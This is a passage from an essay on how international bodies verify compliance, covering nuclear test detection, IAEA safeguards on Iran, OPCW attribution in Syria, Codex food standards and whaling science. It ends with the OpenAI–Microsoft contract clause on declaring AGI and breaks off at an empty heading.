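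Robert Floyd, the CTBTO's executive secretary, replied on 6 February that the network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test at that time (*Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, 2026). More detailed analysis had not changed this finding. On 17 February another American official, Christopher Yeaw, said that a station in Kazakhstan had measured an explosion of magnitude 2.75 about 720 km away, at China's Lop Nur test site. He saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion, and said the data did not fit mining blasts (*US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test*, The Annapurna Express).

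The same day, Floyd (2026) said in a second statement that the network had in fact detected two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, but that nobody could confidently assess their cause from that data alone. The coordinates he gave are roughly 60 km apart, which does not fit well with a single explosion, although location estimates for such faint signals can have large errors.

The Japan Institute of International Affairs' *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) found it unclear why the organisation's account had changed and suggested that the organisation might have been in contact with Washington. The two statements are compatible, since the first was about events that resemble a nuclear test and the second was about any signal at all. But people who read only the first could easily have believed that the stations had recorded nothing. The first statement also sounded closer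 to a verdict than the treaty's division of labour would suggest. The organisation would have done better to publish the faint signals at the start, with the same warning about their cause.

Both statements depend on how small an explosion the network can identify. Floyd put the limit at about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb, and said that the two events were far below it. The treaty's limit is zero. In a statement published by the CTBTO (2019), a group of senior advisers stressed that all the signatories share this "zero-yield" reading. A state could therefore violate the ban with an explosion too small for the network to identify, and a lack of detections would be weak evidence that no such test took place. Tests of AI models have the same weakness when a rule forbids any trace of an ability that evaluators can detect only above a certain level.

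The National Herald's *US official alleges covert Chinese nuclear test in 2020* reports that China called the accusation "entirely unfounded" and said the United States wanted a pretext for resuming its own tests. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that American testing would resume. Nobody has announced a detection of radioactive material from the alleged explosion. Without such a detection, the public evidence falls well short of showing a nuclear test, though it doesn't rule one out.

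The treaty has a procedure for such cases, but it is not available because the treaty has never entered into force. Nine of the 44 states that must ratify it first, including China and the United States, have not done so. If the treaty were in force, the United States could have requested an on-site inspection, based on the network's data or its own intelligence. The Executive Council of 51 governments would have had 96 hours to decide, and approval would have required 30 votes. A team of up to 40 inspectors, none of them American or Chinese, would have reached China within six days of the request to search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres. The deadlines are short because the aftershocks of an underground explosion die away and the most useful radioactive gases decay within weeks or months. An inspection today would therefore probably come too late.

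Part of the inspectors' job would be to gather facts that might help identify a violator. Their report would contain factual findings, with any differing observations attached, and the inspected state would have 48 hours to comment on the draft. The Council would then consider whether anyone had broken the treaty. The *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Centre for International Law, 2019) bars inspectors from taking instructions from any government. But the Council's members are governments, and they decide both whether an inspection may go ahead and what its findings mean. The power to block an inspection may matter more, because a state with enough friends on the Council could prevent the facts from being collected.

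### Nuclear safeguards: a board of governments decides

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA "safeguards". Each state declares what nuclear material it has and how it is used. Inspectors then measure the declared stocks, install cameras and seals, and take samples that can reveal work the state did not declare.

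Under the wording of the IAEA's statute, inspectors report any "non-compliance" to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. The Board calls on the state to remedy it and reports it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. In practice, the Director General describes what a state failed to declare or explain, and the Board, rather than the inspectors, decides whether to call that a violation.

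In November 2024, the IAEA's Board asked for a comprehensive assessment of possible undeclared nuclear material in Iran. Director General Rafael Grossi delivered it on 31 May 2025 as *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2025/25)*, whose introduction describes the request. Governments that already had deep concerns about Iran had chosen the subject and set the deadline, but Grossi's staff decided what the evidence showed.

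IAEA inspectors concluded that Iran had not declared nuclear material and activities at three places, Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. According to The Jakarta Post's *IAEA report spells out past secret nuclear activities in Iran* (2025), they linked sites under investigation to a secret, organised nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s. Iran then kept leftover material or heavily contaminated equipment at Turquzabad from 2009 to 2018. The agency could not determine whether the missing material had been used up, mixed into declared stocks or hidden. Grossi told the Board on 9 June that he could not assure it that Iran's programme was exclusively peaceful until Iran helped resolve these questions.

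People could take quite different messages from this. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* found clear evidence that Iran had violated its obligations, but no evidence of a current illicit programme. Grossi's refusal to give an assurance was just as accurate but sounded much more alarming.

The refusal also had legal weight. Under Article 19 of Iran's safeguards agreement, the Board can act if the agency is unable to verify that no material has gone to weapons, even without proof that any has. A state therefore can't protect itself by keeping inspectors from finding evidence. An evaluator of AI models would need a similar rule for developers that refuse access, since otherwise a refusal would leave it with nothing to report.

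Iran objected at length in *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), a note the IAEA circulated to its members. Iran argued that the assessment relied on documents and photographs from its enemy Israel, revived matters the Board had closed in 2015, and made allegations the agency had never raised with Iran. It also said that sabotage probably explained the uranium particles, and pointed out that the NPT doesn't prohibit enriching uranium to 60%.

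Some of this criticism is persuasive. An inspectorate that uses one state's intelligence against another needs to test it rigorously, and outsiders can't see how well the IAEA did so. But the uranium particles came from the inspectors' own visits, not from a foreign intelligence file. In his opening statement to the Board in June 2025, Grossi said that inspectors had found man-made uranium at three undeclared locations they visited in 2019 and 2020, well after the 2015 decision (IAEA, 2025). The Board also expressed concern about enrichment to 60%, but it based its finding of non-compliance on Iran's failure to cooperate over undeclared material and activities.

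The Board made that finding on 12 June 2025. Nineteen governments voted for it, Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, eleven abstained and two did not vote, according to Chronicle India's *IAEA Finds Iran in Non-Compliance with Nuclear Obligations* (2025). The resolution, published as the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), restates Grossi's conclusions and adds the Board's own legal judgement that Iran's many failures to cooperate amount to "non-compliance with its obligations under its Safeguards Agreement". The Board postponed deciding when to make any report to the Security Council.

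Iran announced a new enrichment site the same day. Israel began bombing Iran the next morning, and the United States joined in on 22 June. Iranian officials said Grossi's report and the resolution had given Israel a pretext. The timing makes the charge understandable, but Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said he had ordered preparations for the attack in November 2024, six months before the report. During the war, Grossi told CNN his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a nuclear weapon. That was consistent with his report, but saying it as prominently before the vote would have been more useful.

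The war also left the agency knowing much less. Iran suspended cooperation by law on 2 July 2025 and has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites. It says the bombing has made safe inspections impossible. Before the strikes, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* reports that nobody outside Iran knows how much survived, although the agency believes more than 200 kg remains at one site.

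A later episode shows more directly how inspectors can lose access because of a political decision. Iran and the agency had agreed on a process for resuming inspections at the bombed facilities. In November 2025 the Board, in a vote the inspectors took no part in, passed another resolution urging Iran to implement safeguards fully and account for its uranium. Iran responded by cancelling the agreement (Davenport 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*).

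The Board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, almost fifteen months after finding it in non-compliance and during a second war. The vote was 23 to 3, with eight abstentions. Russia, China and Iran declared that the step "lacks a legal basis and risks politicizing" a technical matter, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The legal objection looks weak, since the statute provides for such a report once the Board has found non-compliance. The charge of politicization is harder to dismiss, because governments chose when to make the report, and the United States, which proposed it with Britain, France and Germany, was fighting Iran at the time.

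Before the 2026 referral, the IAEA Board last reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006. The Council then ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and imposed several rounds of sanctions when Iran refused. In 2026 Russia and China can veto any new measures and probably will. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). The procedure was the same in both years, so proponents of an "IAEA for AI" should ask which governments would sit above its inspectors and whether those governments would agree to act.

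### Chemical weapons: from "whether" to "who"

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the production and use of chemical weapons. Syria joined in 2013, weeks after an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, on the edge of Damascus. UN investigators confirmed the sarin, but their mandate did not allow them to say who had fired it.

The OPCW repeated that restriction in 2014, when it set up a Fact-Finding Mission to look into reports of chlorine attacks. Chlorine has many legal uses, including water treatment, and becomes a chemical weapon only when someone uses it to poison people. The mission's staff interviewed survivors and doctors, collected soil and pieces of munitions, and had laboratories analyse the samples. They could then report that someone had used chlorine, or probably had. Witnesses often described helicopters overhead, and only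 the government side had helicopters. The mission could record this testimony but could not conclude that the government side was responsible.

In August 2015 the Security Council created a separate body, the OPCW–UN Joint Investigative Mechanism, to identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Russia, the Syrian government's main ally, voted in favour. The Mechanism investigated only incidents in which the Fact-Finding Mission had already found that chemical weapons were used or probably used. Over the next two years, it held the Syrian government responsible for three chlorine attacks and the jihadist group Islamic State (ISIS) for two attacks with sulphur mustard, which blisters the skin and lungs. In October 2017 it also held the government responsible for the sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun that April.

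By then Russia had turned against the mechanism. It vetoed an extension of the mandate two days before the Khan Shaykhun report and two more in mid-November, and the mandate ended. Russia complained that the investigators had never visited the town and had taken no samples at Shayrat, the airbase from which the attacking aircraft allegedly took off. These were real gaps, but the mechanism replied that the town was dangerous to reach and that it had enough evidence from elsewhere. Laboratories had found impurities in the sarin that matched the precursor chemicals in Syria's old stockpile, and the samples they tested included some from the Syrian government. The match makes a staged attack much harder to believe, though it doesn't establish who flew the aircraft.

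### The 2018 vote and its results

With the Security Council blocked, Britain and its allies turned to the OPCW's members, who voted 82 to 24 at a special session on 27 June 2018 to have the secretariat identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. The decision needed two-thirds of the votes cast, or 71 of 106. It covered incidents in which the Fact-Finding Mission had found that chemical weapons were used or likely used and the joint mechanism had not issued a report.

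Russia argued that the convention gives the secretariat no power to assign blame, that only the Security Council can do so, and that the members were in effect amending the treaty by majority vote. Supporters replied that the convention lets the conference of member states review compliance and take measures to secure it. They also cited an annex that requires inspectors to report any information that might identify the origin of the weapons used. The annex is weaker support than they claimed, because knowing where a chemical came from is only part of knowing who used it. The conference's general powers are a better argument. Naming a perpetrator also imposes no penalty, so it does not intrude on the powers that the UN Charter reserves to the Security Council.

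Russia's fear of politicisation was reasonable, since any investigation into a war pleases one side more than the other. But Russia proposed sending attribution back to a council where three Russian vetoes had just blocked it.

The secretariat's new Investigation and Identification Team works to a standard of "reasonable grounds to believe", which is common in UN inquiries and lower than the standard of proof in a criminal court. The team does not claim to be a court and leaves the members to decide whether Syria violated the convention. In April 2020 it attributed three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017 to the Syrian air force, two with sarin and one with chlorine. A year later it also attributed a 2018 chlorine attack on Saraqib to the air force. It has also held ISIS responsible for a 2015 mustard attack, which partly answers the charge that the team exists only to condemn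 the government.

The first report led to action within about a year. In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind the Ltamenah attacks and any chemical weapons it still had. Syria did not comply, and on 21 April 2021 the conference voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend its rights to vote, to stand for the Executive Council and to hold office in the organisation. No OPCW member had lost these rights before. Russia could not veto the decision because the conference has no vetoes. Syria remained bound by all its obligations. The penalty was fairly mild, and nothing suggests that it changed the government's conduct.

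### Douma

The sharpest dispute was over an attack on Douma, near Damascus, on 7 April 2018. Inspectors first reached the site two weeks later. In March 2019, the Fact-Finding Mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon there. Two gas cylinders had ended up in residential buildings, one on a roof terrace and the other on a bed. Russia and Syria maintained that rebels had staged the scene.

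Soon afterwards, someone leaked an engineering assessment by an OPCW inspector, Ian Henderson, who thought the cylinders had more likely been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. Another former inspector complained that his superiors had removed doubts about the chemical evidence from a draft. Russia cited both as proof that the organisation had suppressed inconvenient findings.

The OPCW's Director-General, Fernando Arias, answered that Henderson's paper pointed towards attribution, which was outside the Fact-Finding Mission's mandate, so he had sent it to the new investigation team. This is the least convincing part of the organisation's defence. Whether a cylinder fell from the sky is a physical question, and the mission's own report discussed how the buildings were damaged. In Douma, though, answering that question came close to identifying the culprit, because the rebels had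 no aircraft. The mission could not have analysed the cylinders properly without its findings bearing on who was to blame, and a rule meant to keep its work neutral gave critics a reason to say that it was hiding something.

Other parts of the defence were stronger. An independent inquiry in 2020 found that neither former inspector had seen all the evidence, much of which the mission gathered and analysed after their involvement ended. Critics replied that the inquiry was about breaches of confidentiality and did not re-examine the science. The attribution team re-examined it by commissioning new engineering studies and testing the theory that the rebels had staged the attack. In January 2023 it reported that the theory did not fit the evidence. It found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter dropped the two cylinders, killing 43 people, whom the team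 identified by name.

Russia rejected that report as well. The Syrian government it was defending fell in December 2024, and the new government has let OPCW experts into the country and promised to cooperate. Investigators may now be able to check the findings against military records and former officers' testimony, which they could not obtain while Assad was in power.

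## Food safety and whaling: when a scientific finding does not settle permission

Food additives and whale hunts are mostly out in the open, unlike the events investigated in Syria, which someone wanted to hide. Governments that argue over additives or whaling usually have the scientists' findings. They disagree about whether those findings oblige them to allow the additive or the hunt.

### From a safe dose to a legal limit

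Growth promoters given to pigs leave traces in the pork. The Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA), a group of independent scientists convened by two UN agencies, estimates how much of the drug a person could eat every day for life without appreciable risk. JECFA uses this "acceptable daily intake" and measurements on treated animals to recommend maximum residue limits, which cap the amount of drug in a kilogram of meat.

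The Codex Alimentarius Commission, a UN body of more than 180 governments, decides whether to adopt those limits as an international standard. 3tres3's *UN food safety body sets limits on ractopamine* points out that the Commission doesn't decide whether farmers may use the drug. Each government makes that decision and sets the rules on what shops may sell.

Codex standards are voluntary, but World Trade Organization (WTO) law gives governments a reason to follow them. Under the WTO's agreement on sanitary measures, which the Centre for International Law (2017) reprints, a food rule that conforms to a Codex standard is presumed lawful. A government that wants a stricter rule needs a scientific justification, normally a risk assessment. If the evidence is insufficient, it may act provisionally, but it must look for the missing evidence and review the rule within a reasonable time. The WTO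 cannot repeal a ban that fails these tests, but it can allow the exporting country to raise tariffs in retaliation.

### The safe dose of ractopamine

Ractopamine makes pigs and cattle put on lean meat faster. It stimulates some of the same receptors as adrenaline, so the main worry is that it could affect the hearts of people who eat the meat. When JECFA first reviewed the drug in the early 1990s, it could not find a dose without such effects and set no safe intake.

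By 2004 JECFA had results from six healthy male volunteers who had been given ractopamine. Ungemach's *Ractopamine (addendum)* reports that the most sensitive measurements of the heart showed no effect at 67 micrograms per kilogram of body weight. JECFA divided that dose by 10 to allow for differences between people, and by another 5 to protect sensitive individuals and to allow for the small number of volunteers. It rounded the result down from 1.34 to 1 microgram per kilogram, so someone who weighs 60 kg could take in 60 micrograms a day.

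JECFA proposed limits of 10 micrograms per kilogram in muscle and fat, 40 in liver and 90 in kidney. It calculated that a person who ate meat containing the drug at those limits would take in about 50 micrograms a day, according to FAO (2010). A later estimate, based on typical residues, was 9 micrograms a day.

The volunteers' heart readings are measurements, but the division by 50 is a judgement about how much caution a small study calls for. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) reviewed JECFA's evaluation in 2009 and concluded that the human study could not support any safe intake level. JECFA's secretariat replied that EFSA had relied on the published evaluation without going back to the raw data. That weakens EFSA's review somewhat, but the raw data still cover only six volunteers.

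China raised a different problem, that the earlier studies had left out some organs. Its laboratories in Wuhan, Guangzhou and Beijing fed pigs ractopamine for 30 days and measured residues in those organs. In Wuhan, the lungs, which many people in China eat, held more of the drug than the liver or kidneys, and traces remained nine days after the last dose.

Five JECFA experts reviewed the Chinese data in 2010 and kept the existing limits. They estimated that exposure from the standard cuts was about half the safe intake. They also reasoned that people eat lung in place of other meat, so the higher residues in lung did not indicate a health concern. They directly answered a factual objection, but left lung without a limit of its own.

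### Sixty-nine votes to sixty-seven

Codex normally works by consensus, but its members did not agree on ractopamine. At the 2011 session, whose report the University of Reading (2011) reproduces, supporters of the limits said that JECFA had reviewed the drug three times and that rejecting its advice would set a dangerous precedent. Opponents cited the residues in lung and other open safety questions. They added that many countries forbid drugs whose only purpose is to make animals grow, and that Codex should consider consumers' concerns as well as science. China and the EU, which together produced 70% of the world's pork, warned that a standard without their support would damage Codex's credibility. Delegates spent much of the session voting on whether to hold a vote, and they left the status of the limits unchanged.

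A year later in Rome, Ghana asked for a vote on the limits themselves. USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012) records that members voted 92 to 41 to vote in secret, 68 to 64 to hold a vote on adoption, and 69 to 67 to adopt the limits. WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug* (2012) adds that seven members abstained.

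The EU kept its ban. The European Commission's *Statement by the EU on ractopamine* (2012) cited EFSA's doubts and listed China, Russia, India, Turkey, Iran and Egypt among the countries that would also refuse to approve the drug. The draft conclusions in the Council of the European Union's *Follow up to the adoption of a standard setting maximum residual levels* (2012) cited ethical concerns about animal health and welfare as well as scientific uncertainty, and described Codex as a risk management body that should also weigh non-scientific factors.

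American officials thought the science was a pretext. According to the American Institute in Taiwan (2012), which represents US interests there, the EU first objected because its legislation did not allow such drugs for growth promotion, and only later looked for a scientific rationale. The Institute was arguing for American meat exports, but the order of events it described fits the record. The EU banned this class of drugs in 1996, eight years before JECFA set a safe intake and thirteen years before EFSA reviewed it.

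WTO law gives governments a reason to argue this way. An import ban based on a health risk can survive if the science supports it, but the sanitary agreement has no obvious provision for a ban based on dislike of growth promoters. The United States told the 2011 session that no government would have to permit the use of ractopamine, and that governments could allow imports with confidence that the meat was safe. But once Codex had set a limit, a government would find it harder to defend a ban on importing the meat.

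Delegates at the same 2012 session also argued over whether JECFA should evaluate another growth promoter, zilpaterol. The EU and others opposed the evaluation, arguing that the work would be wasted because they would block any resulting standard. Codex went ahead after a UN lawyer advised that the drug met the usual criteria. The EU's position was more troubling than its vote on ractopamine, because preventing the evaluation would have denied the finding to governments that wanted to use it.

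China, the EU and Thailand still ban ractopamine. Pork Business' *U.S. Pork Industry Speaks Up on Improving Trade Relationship with China* reports that China requires American pork to test negative for the drug. In a January 2020 trade agreement, China promised the United States a risk assessment of ractopamine in pork. More than five years later, the American pork producers' association, NPPC (2025), complained that China had not done one. Taiwan has moved further, agreeing with Washington in February 2026 to align its limits for beef and pork with Codex, subject to its own risk assessments, according to Focus Taiwan.

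### Hormones in beef

The EU had already faced a WTO case over growth promoters. In the 1980s it banned meat from cattle treated with any of six hormones, three natural and three synthetic. JECFA considered five of them safe when farmers used them properly, and Codex adopted standards for those five in 1995 by 33 votes to 29. The United States and Canada challenged the ban at the WTO.

In January 1998, the WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes, ruled that governments may aim for more protection than Codex does and may rely on a minority of scientists if those scientists are qualified and respected. Governments may also consider what happens when farmers misuse a drug. JECFA's finding does not cover misuse, because JECFA evaluates drugs on the assumption that farmers follow the instructions.

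The EU still lost. A ban must have a rational relationship to a risk assessment, and the EU's studies mostly concerned whether hormones can cause cancer in general and did not cover the residues that people would eat in meat from treated cattle. In July 1999 the WTO authorised the United States and Canada to retaliate, and the Americans put 100% duties on European goods worth about $117 million a year.

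According to the National Ag Law Center, the EU commissioned seventeen new studies, and its scientific committee issued three opinions between 1999 and 2002. In 2003 the EU passed a law that banned one hormone, oestradiol, permanently and the other five provisionally. It then argued that it had complied and that the sanctions should end. USTR's *U.S. Oral Statement* (2008) dismissed the law as the old ban in a new form, and a WTO panel agreed with the United States that it lacked a scientific basis.

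In October 2008 the WTO Appellate Body's *United States* (2008) overturned the panel's reasoning. The panel had weighed the competing evidence and in effect decided which scientists were right. It should have asked whether the EU's assessment came from a respectable scientific source, whether its reasoning was coherent and objective, and whether its results supported the ban. The International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *Administrative Law Tools and the “Mood” of the Appellate Body decision* (2008) compared the Appellate Body's approach to administrative law, in which a court typically reviews how an agency reached its decision without making the decision itself.

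The ruling also loosened the condition for provisional bans. The panel had reasoned that because JECFA had found enough evidence to set safe intakes, only a "critical mass" of new evidence could make the science insufficient again. The Appellate Body found this too rigid, because new studies can raise enough doubt to justify caution without overturning everything scientists believed before.

### Experts who review their own findings

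Two of the scientists the panel consulted, Jacques Boisseau and Alan Boobis, had taken part in JECFA's evaluations of the hormones. The EU's assessment rejected JECFA's conclusions, so the panel was asking them to judge a criticism of their own work. The Appellate Body held that this compromised the fairness of the proceedings.

Nobody had to show that either man was dishonest. The United States had argued in a submission published by USTR that the choice of experts did not violate the EU's right to due process. That view has a practical basis, because the people who know most about a narrow scientific question have often helped to write the official answer. But they can explain how JECFA reached its conclusions without also assessing a rival report. A body that certifies AI capabilities would need a similar rule, since the evaluators who know a disputed test best may well have designed it.

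The ruling governs the experts who advise WTO panels, not JECFA's internal procedures. Boobis was one of the five who reviewed China's ractopamine data in 2010. He was well qualified, and JECFA had good reason to want continuity. Still, when supporters of the limits told Codex that JECFA had reviewed them three times, they were counting one committee's checks on its own work. A review by a separate group might have done more to persuade China.

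After discarding the panel's analysis, the Appellate Body could not decide whether the 2003 ban was lawful. It told the parties to start new proceedings and left both the ban and the sanctions in place, so EU exporters went on paying the duties. The University of Reading's *WTO News Item, 14 November 2008* (2008) reports that the EU called the ruling one of the most important the Appellate Body had issued.

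The EU and the United States ended the dispute by bargaining. In May 2009 the EU agreed to admit a duty-free quota of high-quality beef from untreated cattle, and the United States agreed to wind down its sanctions. A further agreement in 2019 reserved most of the quota, eventually 35,000 of 45,000 tonnes, for American producers. The EU still bans beef from hormone-treated cattle, and no WTO ruling has decided whether the science behind its 2003 law is good enough. A new case might not settle the matter either, because a government that lost before a panel could appeal to the Appellate Body, which has lacked the members it needs to hear appeals since December 2019.

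### The whale procedure

Governments created the International Whaling Commission by treaty in 1946, and it had a scientific committee almost from the start. The treaty requires changes to the Commission's whaling rules to "be based on scientific findings", according to Donovan and Hammond's *Scientific Committee Handbook*. In 1982, after decades of overhunting, the Commission set all commercial catch limits at zero, starting with the 1985–86 seasons. The wording of this moratorium implied that better science might later allow other limits, and the Scientific Committee spent more than eight years on a method for setting them, according to the United Nations.

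The committee's method, called the Revised Management Procedure, calculates a catch limit from the record of past catches and surveys of the whale population, including their margins of error. The scientists tested it in computer simulations, including cases in which the surveys were wrong. The limit would be zero for any population that had fallen below 54% of its size before hunting began. If a population originally numbered 100,000, whalers could catch none until it had recovered to 54,000, and the quotas after that would let it grow past 70,000.

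The committee unanimously supported the method, but the Commission declined to adopt it at Kyoto in May 1993. The committee's chair, the British biologist Philip Hammond, resigned. In The Independent's *Head of whaling body quits over 'political move'*, he said the reasons "were nothing to do with science, they were political". In his resignation letter, he asked what the point of a scientific committee was if the Commission treated its unanimous recommendations with contempt.

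*Politics and science in the whaling debate*, a reply on The Independent's letters page, asked whether Hammond expected a minority of whaling nations to dominate the Commission. It added that nobody outside the committee had established that its simulations were right. The first point is much stronger. The second would have been a reason to commission an outside review, which is not what the majority wanted.

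Hammond stressed that adopting the procedure would not have ended the moratorium. Governments would still have had to debate whether whalers can kill humanely and how observers would check the catch. This makes the refusal at Kyoto look worse, because the majority could have accepted the method and kept the ban, as it soon did. By the time of its *Annual Report 1999* (1999), the International Whaling Commission had accepted and endorsed the procedure but would not implement it until members agreed on an inspection and observer system. Members never agreed on one, and the zero catch limits remain.

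### Research whaling in court

The whaling treaty has an exception that depends on what counts as science. Article VIII lets a government issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", and whales killed under such a permit don't count against the moratorium. Japan used this exception for a large Antarctic programme called JARPA II. Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice in 2010 and argued that the programme was in fact commercial whaling.

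In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the International Court of Justice asked first whether Japan's whaling programme involved scientific research, and then whether the programme's design and implementation, including the killing of whales, were reasonable in relation to its stated objectives. The court declined to adopt Australia's proposed definition of scientific research and said it was not called upon to resolve matters of scientific or whaling policy.

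JARPA II passed the first test because the Court accepted that its activities could broadly count as research. It failed the second by twelve votes to four. Japan had planned to take about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks a year, but had not properly explained how it chose those numbers or seriously studied whether non-lethal methods could replace some of the killing. It caught far fewer whales than planned, including no humpbacks, and continued as if the shortfall made no difference to the research. The programme killed about 3,600 minke whales, and Japan could cite only two peer-reviewed papers that came from it.

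The judges compared the programme with its own stated purpose, so they did not have to decide whether Antarctic minke whales were plentiful or whether Japan's hypotheses were any good. Similarly, the WTO's Appellate Body said the panel should have tested whether the EU's assessment was coherent. But a judge still needs some view of good research to decide whether a sample size is "reasonable", and the Court heard scientific experts from both sides. It relied less on the whaling body's own reviewers. Nick Gales, an Australian government scientist who testified for his country, said in the Australian Antarctic Division's *The laws of whaling* that members of the Scientific Committee often dismissed criticism of the programme as political, which made many of their colleagues reluctant to take sides.

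The Court ordered Japan to revoke its permits for JARPA II. Payne (2014) observed in *Australia v. Japan* that the judgment did not rule out future whaling within the treaty's terms. Japan returned to the Antarctic in 2015 with a redesigned programme and a smaller quota. It left the Whaling Commission in 2019 and now hunts commercially in its own waters, under catch limits that it says it calculates with the Revised Management Procedure.

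### Ignored science or lawful choice

The whaling treaty's text supports Hammond's complaint. The treaty requires rules based on scientific findings and lists the orderly development of the whaling industry among its aims. A permanent ban on hunting healthy stocks is hard to reconcile with that aim. In *The International Whaling Commission*, the UK Government says it opposes all whaling except limited subsistence hunting by aboriginal communities, so no population estimate could change its position.

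The Revised Management Procedure is a method for calculating how many whales people can take without depleting the stock. It doesn't determine whether they should hunt whales at all. Under the treaty, member governments decide on amendments, and raising the catch limits above zero takes three-quarters of the votes. A government that thinks killing whales is cruel can vote against raising the limits while accepting every number the committee produces. The majority acted within its powers, though it would have been more honest to adopt the procedure in 1993 and defend the ban on ethical grounds.

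Since 1995, Codex principles have allowed members who agree on the level of health protection but differ over other considerations to abstain from accepting a standard without stopping the others from adopting it. The EU could have abstained on ractopamine and defended its import ban on animal welfare grounds. This would have carried a legal risk, but perhaps a smaller one than it seemed in 2012. In 2014, the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that public moral concern about animal welfare could in principle justify an import ban, although it found fault with how the EU had applied its ban on seal products.

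China's case is different because its stated objection was about safety. In 2011 China told Codex that it could consider the limits once scientists had completed the relevant risk assessment and resolved the safety issues, and it later promised to carry out its own assessment. If the pork producers are right that it never did, the charge of ignoring science fits China better than it fits a government that openly objects to growth promoters or whaling.

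## The OpenAI–Microsoft panel that was to verify AGI

Governments in Codex and the Whaling Commission could accept the scientists' findings and still vote as they liked. OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, and Microsoft, its largest investor, instead signed a contract under which a finding that an AI system had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI) would automatically change what each company could use, sell and charge for. From October 2025, a panel of outside experts was to verify any such finding. The companies appear to have dropped the panel six months later, without saying publicly who would sit on it.

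Contracts like this work well when the triggering fact is easy to check. A storm insurance policy, for example, can pay out as soon as the wind at a named weather station passes a stated speed. OpenAI and Microsoft's trigger was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which no instrument measures.

### The board's power to declare AGI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and received a commercial licence to its technology. OpenAI said at the time that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". The contract became public only in 2026, as an exhibit at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against both companies. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, the 36-page contract defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI had already used almost the same words in its charter, a statement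 of the company's mission.

The board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI would decide when the company had reached AGI. VentureBeat's *OpenAI’s six-member board will decide when we’ve attained AGI* quotes OpenAI as saying that AGI would be "excluded from IP [intellectual property] licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft". The nonprofit's mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and the exclusion would have kept Microsoft, an investor, from holding commercial rights to it.

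Microsoft's executives had few reservations about the clause in 2019, The Information reports, because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. The clause became more threatening as Microsoft's investment grew, reaching about $13 billion by early 2023. In planning documents from that time, Microsoft targeted a return of $92 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026).

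The board was a poor choice of fact-finder because it governed one of the two parties to the contract. The other party, Microsoft, also had some influence over who sat on it. After the board fired OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, he discussed candidates for a new board by text message with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its technology chief, Kevin Scott. Nadella answered "No" to one name, and Scott answered "Strong strong no" to another. Microsoft had no seat on the board, but GeekWire, which found the messages among the exhibits in Musk's lawsuit, calls this a "shadow veto". Musk's side selected the exhibits, so they give only a partial picture.

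### A definition in dollars

In December 2024, The Information reported that the companies had agreed on a more concrete test in 2023. According to the report, as quoted in Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026), OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors. Documents that OpenAI gave to investors put that total at about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profit requirement as an addition to the older definition, so a system would have had to pass both tests.

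The profit test made sense as a commercial term for Microsoft, which could not lose its access until OpenAI had a system able to pay its early investors in full. OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029, so that point was a long way off. Many people nevertheless found it absurd to define intelligence by profit. Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* asked why the companies hadn't tied their partnership to profits and left AGI out of it.

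The test was also less concrete than it looked, because a system's "ability to generate" $100 billion is a forecast, while accountants can count only profits already made. OpenAI could have made an optimistic forecast long before the money arrived, and Microsoft could have disputed it with a more pessimistic one.

By 2025 the two companies disagreed openly about the clause, which Microsoft wanted removed. OpenAI's executives believed they were close to being able to declare AGI, according to unnamed sources in a press report excerpted in OODA Loop's *OpenAI Microsoft rift hinges on how smart AI can get*, while Nadella doubted that anyone could reach it.

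### The agreement of October 2025

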